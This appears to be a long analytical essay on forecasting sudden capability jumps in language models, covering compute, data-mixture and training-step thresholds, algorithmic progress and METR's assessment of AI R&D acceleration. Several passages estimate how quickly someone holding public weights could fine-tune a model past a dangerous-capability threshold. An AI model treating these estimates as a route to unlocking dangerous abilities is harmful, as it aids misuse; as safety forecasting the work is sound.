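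They first tested whether these measures could rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. They used four benchmarks to learn how to combine the measures, then predicted the order of the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. They also extrapolated scores within training runs across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. This is a longer range than Snell's, but extrapolating a score is a different task from locating a jump when every score is flat. If no model has succeeded yet, a forecaster can see that the measure is improving but doesn't know what value it has to reach. Ranking models below the threshold doesn't require knowing that value, so the method can help there.

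For tasks with a fixed answer, the scoring rule can supply the missing value. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the kind of calculation used by Schaeffer and colleagues to models that always choose among their top few tokens. It finds that −log p is proportional to N·S^(−α), where p is the chance of getting all N tokens right, S is the model's scale and α is a constant. The paper treats the resulting jump as predictable and claims that longer answers make it sharper. But when S is plotted on a logarithmic axis, longer answers only shift the curve, as in the example of the 20-token answers. The formula therefore does not describe a strict transition either.

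This explanation can't cover tasks whose answer is a single token. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small until the jump, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump occurred during training rather than between model sizes, but it shows that a continuous measure of the right answer does not always rise early.

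Training several copies of a model at each size may make a jump easier to locate. Some of the copies trained by Zhao and colleagues succeeded at sizes where most still failed, so a developer could extrapolate the share of successes instead of the typical score. This would require many training runs at each size, which is affordable for small transformers but not for the largest language models. Nobody has derived a formula for how the share should grow with size.

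### Precursors and curve fits

On the Bethe lattice, a theory connects the mean cluster size to the threshold, but forecasters have no such theory for any of the measures they have used across model sizes.

Snell's method resembles another physical procedure, in which one shifts a threshold until it is within reach. Suppose someone wants to know the boiling point of water at sea level but can't heat it above 80 °C. They could lower the pressure and find that water boils at 60 °C under 19.9 kilopascals and at 80 °C under 47.4. Fitting the Clausius–Clapeyron relation to these two points gives 99.6 °C at sea level, while fitting a straight line of temperature against pressure gives 119 °C. The first forecast is good only because the relation describes how boiling point depends on pressure. In the emergence law, the amount of fine-tuning data corresponds to pressure, but Snell and colleagues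 chose the formula because it fitted well. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

The evidence for precursors is better within a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Small transformers acquire induction only after they learn to attend to the previous token, and Howe used this earlier change to forecast the later one. The precursor has a mechanistic explanation, but it can still give false alarms. When Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the precursor appeared in all ten models that had no way to acquire induction. Requiring a behavioural signal as well removed these false alarms. Howe treats forecasting across model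 sizes as a different problem.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a rate law based on nucleation, the process by which steam bubbles form in superheated water. With constants fitted to five Pythia models, the law predicted the timing of a jump in six others to within 25 per cent. The target ability's own curve was flat before the jump, so the forecast depended on a precursor. However, five of the six were variants of the Pythia models trained on data with duplicates removed. Howe found that five Pythia models, with and without duplicates, all acquired induction after about the same number of tokens, so such similar models are only a weak test of a general law.

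Curve fits can thus sometimes predict jumps between one model size and the next, over a factor of two to four in compute. To make these fits, someone must have already named the ability and collected hundreds of examples of it. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, as a model carrying out a cyberattack would. A dangerous ability may also become a concern before a model can do the task from a short prompt, because anyone who can fine-tune a weaker model on the same examples could reach the ability sooner.

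## How much warning does a threshold in compute give?

The best forecasts by Snell and colleagues came when existing models had used between a quarter and a half of the compute that the jump required. How many months of warning that provides depends on how fast developers increase compute. If the largest training run uses C_now today, and that figure grows by a factor g every year, it reaches a threshold C_c once C_now·gᵗ = C_c. The warning time in years is therefore

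t = ln(C_c/C_now)/ln(g).

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that g was between 4 and 5 for the most advanced models. With g = 5, the 4.3-fold look-ahead on MMLU gives 10.9 months of warning, and the 1.9-fold look-ahead on CommonsenseQA gives 4.8 months. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the warning times would lengthen to about 16 and 7 months.

Warning time grows with the logarithm of the look-ahead, so doubling the warning means squaring the look-ahead. Two years of warning at g = 5 would require a forecast that works across a 25-fold increase in compute, far more than Snell and colleagues achieved. The formula also counts warning time from the day the latest model is finished, so the time a forecaster then spends fine-tuning a series of checkpoints, fitting the curve and convincing somebody of the result reduces the warning.

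### The threshold falls while compute rises

The formula treats C_c as fixed, but developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so the same result takes less compute each year. If the compute required falls by a factor h per year, the threshold comes down to meet the rising compute:

C_now·gᵗ = C_c/hᵗ, and so t = ln(C_c/C_now)/ln(g·h).

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That puts h at about 2.8, or between 1.8 and 5.3. With g = 5, the four look-aheads then give these warning times in months:

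| Benchmark | Look-ahead in compute | Fixed threshold | Halves every 14 months | Halves every 8 months | Halves every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 10.9 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10.1 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

At the central estimate, someone who ignored algorithmic progress would overestimate the warning by about 65 per cent. At the same estimate, a developer who never exceeded its current compute would still reach a threshold set at 4.3 times that amount after about 17 months, through algorithmic progress alone.

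Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict standard texts, not when abilities appear. Their figures apply to a capability threshold only if the ability appears at a fixed loss, and changing the training corpus can change that loss. So the true h for a particular ability could be higher or lower than the average for text prediction.

An error in C_c becomes an error in the date by the same formula. If the true threshold is a third of the forecast, the jump comes 8.2 months early at g = 5, or 5 months early if the threshold also halves every 8 months. An error that large is quite possible, since a miss of 0.1 nats can amount to a factor of three in compute. An 8.2-month error would leave 2.7 of the 10.9 months of warning that the MMLU look-ahead gives. It would leave none of the warning from the CommonsenseQA look-ahead, because the latest model would already be past the threshold when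 the forecaster announced that it was months away. Faster growth shortens the warning and the error by the same proportion.

### Compute arrives in steps

The smooth curve C_now·gᵗ is an average over many models. An individual developer finishes one model, then trains another with several times the compute, and the only models in between are the checkpoints of the new run.

Suppose the next model uses ten times as much compute as the last. A threshold at 4.3 times the last model's compute is then 43 per cent of the way through the run, and one at 1.9 times is 19 per cent of the way through. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, so the model would cross the first threshold after six or seven weeks and the second after about three. These figures are rough because a part-trained large model usually predicts text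 less well than a smaller one trained to completion with the same compute. At g = 5, tenfold steps come about 17 months apart. A forecast made just after the previous model was finished could therefore give more than a year's notice, but one made on the day the new run starts would give only about three to seven weeks.

Large steps in compute also take the new model beyond the range of the forecast. If the thresholds of different abilities are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute, a forecast from the previous model that looks ahead 4.3-fold would miss 37 per cent of those inside a tenfold step, and one that looks ahead 1.9-fold would miss 72 per cent. A threshold at five times the old compute, for example, comes within a 4.3-fold look-ahead when the new run is about 12 per cent complete, and the model reaches it at 50 per cent. The developer would have five to seven weeks between those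 points to carry out the whole forecast on a model still in training.

OpenAI's figures show how uneven progress in pretraining can be. The company published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times faster. A loss 0.1 above a threshold would take four and a half years to reach it at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who knew the threshold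 exactly but used the trend of the previous three years to estimate the time left would have been wrong by a factor of seven.

The size of that acceleration is open to doubt. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is a small sample. A change in how the models split text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison. gw accepts the jump but offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it fixed its problems, it could apply the research accumulated in that time and use hardware it already had.

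If that explanation is right, the sudden fall in loss can occur without a lasting change in the pace of research, but the formula can overstate the warning. C_now is the compute used in the last successful run, while the size of the next run is limited by the hardware the developer has available. A company that already owns enough chips for a run ten times larger does not have to wait 17 months for compute to grow, so the warning is only the time needed to prepare the run and carry out part of it.

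### Compute that the index leaves out

A threshold stated in pretraining loss reflects only pretraining compute, but developers now also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning and at run time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers can do this long after a model's pretraining has ended. Run-time compute is what a finished model uses on a task, and it rises when the model writes longer reasoning or makes more attempts.

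OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 are again the clearest case. thezvi concludes that their progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have seen almost no change in the distance to a threshold while the models became far more capable. On three of the four capability measures it examined, Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models, although several other curves fitted each measure well.

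More attempts can replace a large amount of training compute when someone can recognise a correct answer. In the earlier example with 20-token answers, a model trained with 10²² FLOP got 1.2 per cent of answers exactly right, and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP got 57 per cent. If each attempt by the weaker model succeeds independently with a probability of 1.2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.988ⁿ, which reaches 57 per cent after about 70 attempts. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes more than four years at g = 5, whereas 70 attempts may take an afternoon. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it usually needs more attempts than this. But repeated attempts are well suited to attacks on software when a program can test whether each attack worked.

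Use of run-time compute can also grow much faster than training compute. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents. The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to about $2,400 in October, an increase of about 60 per cent in a month. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows by 14 per cent a month. Part of the increase in agent use came from running more agents in parallel on separate tasks, which does not make any one agent more capable, but the increase does show that a budget decision can change run-time compute within weeks.

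The three kinds of compute should not simply be added together, because an operation used for reinforcement learning does not have the same effect as one used for pretraining, and run-time compute is measured per task. It is better to treat the pretraining threshold as changing with the other two, as water's boiling point changes with pressure. A forecaster would then need a counterpart to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation that gives the pretraining threshold for each amount of reinforcement learning and run-time compute.

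### When the pace doubles

A constant h is an assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside examination so far of whether progress is speeding up. Staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and conducted about fifteen interviews.

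thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

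METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so g has stayed the same and h has risen. Suppose that the earlier pace corresponded to g = 5 and a threshold that halved every 8 months, so that g·h was about 14, and that the index rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of g·h. Doubling the pace then squares g·h to about 200. With g still at 5, h must have risen from 2.8 to about 40. The warning time would have halved, and someone who tracked only training compute would not have noticed.

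Other estimates of the acceleration are lower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, according to the Russian news report, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. That is a ratio of about 1.2, though the periods and versions of the index differ. The warning times in months are as follows:

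| Pace of progress | Relative to the earlier pace | 4.3× look-ahead | 1.9× look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 1 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's index against Epoch's | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| METR, low end for Anthropic | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| METR, central estimate for Anthropic | 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| METR, high end for Anthropic | 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Further acceleration would matter little for look-aheads this short. If the pace started at METR's central estimate and doubled every year, the warning would shrink only from 3.3 months to 3.0. The effect would be larger for a longer look-ahead. A thousandfold one, if anybody could produce it, would give 11 months instead of almost 16.

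Whether to expect further acceleration depends on what caused the first. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up is due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, in which case better models could speed up progress again. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and has been steady since. Anthropic's pace did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. This is a good objection to extrapolating the acceleration, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But even if the pace does not rise again, a lasting doubling still halves the warning for Anthropic's models.

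METR lists further reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, including an unusually slow period at Anthropic beforehand and an index that favours tasks with checkable answers. It also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

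Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing material includes the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, as well as forecasts for future models. Outsiders would need those numbers to estimate g and h for Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

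Critics also question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR's updated rules would require recusal in such a case. METR takes no money from AI companies. The same article says that OpenAI's study had richer data and found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

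The public's figure for current training compute, C_now, is also out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. A forecaster who takes C_now from the latest released model sets it too low, and a threshold that seems to be at four times current compute may be much closer or already passed.

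Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research shows how long it can take to establish a model's position, although company policy sets this threshold and it is not a calculated critical point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, whereas a look-ahead of 4.3 times lasts about fourteen weeks at the doubled pace.

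## How much warning does a threshold in data give?

A developer chooses the training text before a run starts and can measure what it contains. If researchers knew that a capability appears once a training set contains a certain number of examples, or a certain share of text on some subject, the developer could check the data against that threshold before paying for training. Developers also set the compute budget in advance, but they can change the data without changing the budget, for example by removing documents. Some of the thresholds calculated for small networks, such as the percolation threshold, are already thresholds in data.

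### Two solutions and a crossing point

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for data thresholds. The theory does not follow a single network through training. It considers every possible setting of the parameters and weights each one by how well it explains the n training examples. Most of the weight gathers around a few distinct solutions, and the one with the largest share has the lowest free energy,

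F = nL + λ·ln n.

Here L is the solution's average loss per example, and λ is its learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. As n grows, parameter settings must be closer to the solution to fit the data, so the share of all settings that fit shrinks as n^−λ. The second term is the negative logarithm of that share. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters makes the fit worse.

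Suppose a network can handle a task either with a crude rule or with a more complex method whose loss is lower by ΔL and whose learning coefficient is higher by Δλ. The complex method has the lower free energy once n·ΔL exceeds Δλ·ln n, which means

n/ln n > Δλ/ΔL.

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the threshold is about 4,200 examples. Doubling Δλ to 10 or halving ΔL to 0.005 raises it to about 9,100.

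To predict a threshold, a forecaster needs L and λ for both the current solution and the one that would replace it, just as calculating water's boiling point requires figures for both liquid and steam. Researchers can estimate λ for a network they have trained, but before a capability appears, they have no network with that solution to measure.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, avoided this problem by studying a network with only 18 parameters, whose solutions they could work out on paper. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. When its weights are plotted as arrows in a plane, the tips form regular polygons. The pentagon solution represents five of the inputs and has L = 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon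 solution represents all six and has L = 0.04819 and λ = 8.5.

With these values, the formula above gives a threshold of about 445 examples for the change from pentagon to hexagon. Chen and colleagues predicted 601, because they kept a constant term that the short formula leaves out. This constant raises the threshold by 35 per cent and depends on which parameter values they assumed were likely before seeing any data. They say that such constants are not well understood. When they drew parameter settings at random according to their weights, the hexagon took over from the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, which agrees well with their prediction.

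Ordinary training behaved differently when Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, well above the threshold, starting from a square. In several runs it jumped to a pentagon, but they never saw it go on to a hexagon. They suggest that this second jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The pentagon persisted after the hexagon had become favourable, as superheated water stays liquid above its boiling point. They conjecture that every jump in training corresponds to a crossing of free energies, but the missing jump to a hexagon shows that a crossing need not produce a jump.

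### Enough examples to stop memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a similar competition in one-layer transformers that learn to add numbers modulo 113. A network can memorise the sums in its training set or learn a general method of addition. Training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, but the general method does not. Above a critical dataset size, the general method therefore incurs a smaller penalty.

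The theory predicts that this size exists and doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, but not what the size is. To test the theory, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general method from all 12,769 possible sums and trained them further on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on other sums fell to nearly zero. Accuracy fell at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay.

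The threshold depended on the network's weights at the start of training. One network that began with random weights ended at about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general method ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. If other abilities behave this way, a developer who retrains a model on filtered data to remove an ability may find that the model keeps it with half the data or less than it needed to learn it.

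Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, measured how long small transformers took to generalise. On modular addition, the models needed about 3,500 steps near the critical data size and about 500 with much more data. A developer who gradually reduced the data would therefore see generalisation take longer before it failed, but one who started with too little data and added more would see only failure until the threshold.

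The threshold was less distinct with real text. When the network had to label film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy rose from about 67 per cent with too little data to about 80 per cent with enough. On a larger set of business reviews, discarding 90 per cent of the data lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also had to make the initial weights ten times larger than usual to produce delayed generalisation, so these results are weak evidence about normal training.

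### The number of distinct tasks

Total data can be the wrong thing to count. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the parameters. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers that, with some noise, determined the output for each input. The prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs, and the transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

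A model trained on few tasks treated every prompt as one of those tasks and did badly on new ones. With enough training tasks, a model could solve new ones almost as well as any method could. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a transformer with eight layers, and at about 2,900 for one with four.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the models more examples of each task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra data made the models rely more on their training tasks when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and made them better at new tasks when it was above. The change became sharper with more data per task, as a strict transition should. A developer who enlarged a training set without making it more varied could therefore make a model worse at new tasks, so the number of tokens does not show how close the threshold is.

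A learner that minimised its training loss perfectly would have kept relying on the known tasks until there were many more of them. The real transformer fell short of that minimum, so it could solve new tasks after training on far fewer. A forecast based on perfect training would have placed the ability too late, whereas in the polygon network such a forecast placed the hexagon too early. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold considerably, and more layers or wider embeddings raised it, so a threshold measured under one set of training choices doesn't carry over to another.

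### The share of the mixture

Only one of these data thresholds has been tested on models with billions of parameters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. Each biography stated five facts, such as the person's birth city and employer.

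Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when the biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the training mixture, and started to improve only above 30 per cent. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to 30 per cent, then reached 80 per cent accuracy at 40 per cent. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so strict scoring does not explain them. Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20 per cent of the mixture, the 70-million-parameter model still knew almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

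The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, M, and the lowest overall loss comes from using it where it reduces loss the most. Storing a little more about a fact reduces the loss in proportion to f, the frequency of that fact in the training text. Using the same capacity on web text reduces the loss by the slope of the scaling law. If the loss on web text is C + A·M^−α, that slope is αA·M^−(α+1). Learning the fact pays only when f is larger than the slope, so the threshold frequency follows

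f_c ∝ M^−(α+1).

Gu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the thresholds they measured gave 1.152. A model with ten times the capacity should learn facts 19 times rarer according to the theory, or 14 times rarer according to the measurements. The error is on the safe side for someone extrapolating from small models, because the theory predicts that larger models will learn a fact sooner than they do.

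In existing models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families. The test used questions about facts from Wikipedia, with page views as a rough measure of how often each fact occurs in training text. A developer therefore can't judge a corpus safe for all model sizes, because text too rare for one model to learn from may be common enough for a larger one. Testing a small model trained on the same mixture may not reveal this, because its score is near zero.

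Deleting data can push a model over the threshold. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies and repeated the others more often. Accuracy was about 40 per cent when they kept 56 per cent of the biographies, but near zero when they kept 62.5 per cent, although each biography then appeared only a tenth less often.

Most of this evidence concerns facts, but small models showed the same pattern on a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Gu and colleagues caution that a varied collection of real documents may show no clear jump, because its contents differ in difficulty and each item may have its own threshold.

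### From years to hours

Ordinary growth in training sets would give long warnings. If developers increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. At that rate, a threshold at twice today's number of examples is about 10 months away, and one at ten times is about 34 months away, if relevant examples remain the same share of the text.

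If the threshold is a frequency, enlarging the corpus without changing its composition has no effect, but enlarging the model lowers the threshold. If the exponents that Gu and colleagues found hold for the largest models, a fact that appears at a tenth of the threshold frequency would become learnable after 27 to 30 months. These figures apply only if the mixture stays the same. A developer who included ten times as much text on the subject could cross either threshold in the next run, although a check of the new mixture would still come before training began.

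Fine-tuning on a small specialised set removes most of this warning, since anyone who holds a model's weights can do it. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, with strong results. Gu and colleagues continued the training of existing models on much larger amounts of text. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the time each job would take on a machine that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a few modern AI chips can do together:

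| Model | Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters | 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, ten passes (assumed) | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 hour |
| 410 million parameters | 32 billion tokens | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours |
| 1 billion parameters | 64 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 days |
| 65 billion parameters | 64 billion tokens (hypothetical) | 2.5 × 10²² | 289 days |

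Whether someone can cross a threshold in days therefore depends on how many tokens the ability requires. A hundred such machines would cut the last job to about three days, but few people have access to that many. None of these studies measured how many fine-tuning examples a dangerous ability requires. The 1,000 examples may only have brought out abilities that pretraining had already produced, a possibility that Snell and colleagues' emergence law also leaves open.

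The mixture threshold also offers little protection once the weights are public. It arises because facts compete with web text for capacity, and in the theory it disappears when a model trains only on equally frequent facts. A developer can't train that way without damaging the model's general abilities. Gu and colleagues stopped one run, in which real biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, after 20 billion tokens for this reason. Someone who wants a single dangerous ability can accept the damage and train only on data relevant to it.

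For a model with public weights, the warning may thus be only the time it takes to collect the examples, and rewriting existing text can shorten that time. Gu and colleagues added short summaries of the same biographies, equal to 30 per cent of the original text, while keeping the overall share of biographical text at 10 per cent. The already trained 410-million-parameter model then learned 20 times as many facts, although the summaries added no new information.

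## How much warning does a threshold in training steps give?

Some abilities appear partway through a training run, after the developer has fixed the model's size and chosen its data. If the developer knew in advance that an ability would appear 60 per cent of the way through a 100-day run at constant speed, they would have 60 days' warning when the run began. Nobody has such a figure for a dangerous ability, so the warning has to come from measurements during the run, and it lasts only from the first clear signal to the jump.

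### Tokens into minutes

The best-documented jump within a language model's training run is a sudden improvement at using earlier text, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. It coincides with the formation of induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Barez and colleagues recount that Catherine Olsson and colleagues tracked the change in 2022 by subtracting the loss on a text's 50th token from the loss on its 500th, which isolates how much the model gains from the extra context. That difference changed abruptly, while the ordinary loss curve showed only a small bump.

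Dividing such a window by the speed of the run converts it into clock time. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. The run processes about 4.2 billion tokens an hour, so the window opens 36 minutes after the start and closes 36 minutes later. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run has a million steps, one every 8.6 seconds, and the induction heads form over 250 of them. If the developer tested a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens, as Du and colleagues did, the first test would come about nine hours after the induction heads had formed.

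A threshold in steps depends on the batch size. With batches of 3 million tokens, the same window would take 833 steps. The architecture can also move the threshold, even one stated in tokens. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The random seed matters less for most abilities. Barez and colleagues report that runs with different seeds generally acquire abilities at similar stages, although some runs differ substantially.

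A complicated ability may take longer to form than induction, which relies on a simple mechanism. A score can also jump abruptly when the network is changing gradually inside. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp change in behaviour. In such cases, measuring the heads could give earlier warning than the score.

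### Progress that the score does not show

A progress measure is a number calculated from a network's internals that changes steadily while a mechanism forms. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues found hidden progress of this kind on sparse parity, the odd-or-even task from which Nam and colleagues built their skills. The network's weights on the relevant positions grow gradually, but the error stays flat for most of training and drops only once those weights are large enough. The error curve therefore resembles that of a network trying out positions at random until it finds the right ones. Seeing the weight growth directly requires knowing which positions are relevant.

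In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found progress measures for grokking in a small transformer that learned addition modulo a prime number. They first worked out how the finished network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies, each going round the circle a different number of times, and picks the answer on which the frequencies agree. Nanda and colleagues then tested how well the network at each saved checkpoint did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The circular method had been forming gradually while test accuracy was still flat. Accuracy jumped only when this method came to dominate and training removed the memorised answers.

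These measures could not have served as a warning in that first run, because Nanda and colleagues derived them by studying the trained network. They had to know that its method used circles and which frequencies it had picked, which vary from run to run. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to know the frequencies by comparing the main patterns of activity in a network with all 96 waves that could play a part in addition modulo 97. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match rose from about 0.12 at the start of training to 0.62 at the jump. Anyone repeating the task could follow this rise during training, but only because they know that the solution consists of waves around a circle.

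Internal changes sometimes come first in language models too. Barez and colleagues mention models in which attention to grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and others in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge. They caution that nearly all this evidence is retrospective, because researchers first identified the finished mechanism, then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's forecasts of induction are closer to a real test, but they also start from a mechanism that researchers had already analyzed. A progress measure is therefore most promising for an ability that an earlier model has acquired, and only if the new model learns it by the same mechanism.

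### Slower recovery from disturbances

Systems recover more slowly from disturbances near a continuous transition. This critical slowing down is a warning sign that we can use without knowing anything about the new state. It also occurs before some sudden jumps, if the valley the system sits in flattens until it disappears.

Suppose someone measures a quantity at regular intervals, and x is its distance from its resting value. In the simplest model,

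xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise, with a = e^(−r·Δt),

where r is the recovery rate and Δt the time between measurements. The factor a is also the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the noise has variance s², the variance of x is s²/(1 − a²). As recovery slows, a rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit. It is 1.3 times s² at a = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

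Extrapolating r to zero gives an estimate of when the jump might happen, but the errors are large. Suppose the autocorrelation rises from 0.80 to 0.90 over 10,000 training steps. A straight line through the two corresponding recovery rates reaches zero after another 8,900 steps. But an estimate of 0.90 from 100 measurements has a standard error of about 0.04. If the true value is 0.94, the line reaches zero after 3,800 steps, and if it is 0.86, after 21,000. Climate scientists have the same problem when they use slower recovery to estimate when the Atlantic's overturning circulation might collapse. Their estimates span many decades and depend heavily on assumptions about the data.

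The method can also miss a jump, because noise can throw the system out of its valley while the valley is still deep, before recovery has slowed. It can give a false alarm when the noise grows, because a larger s² raises the variance even if no transition is approaching. This is a particular problem in training, where the noise depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Switching to smaller batches increases the variance, and lowering the learning rate, as developers usually do late in a run, may hide a real increase. The simple model also assumes a fixed resting value, but a network in training keeps moving.

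### Attempts to predict grokking

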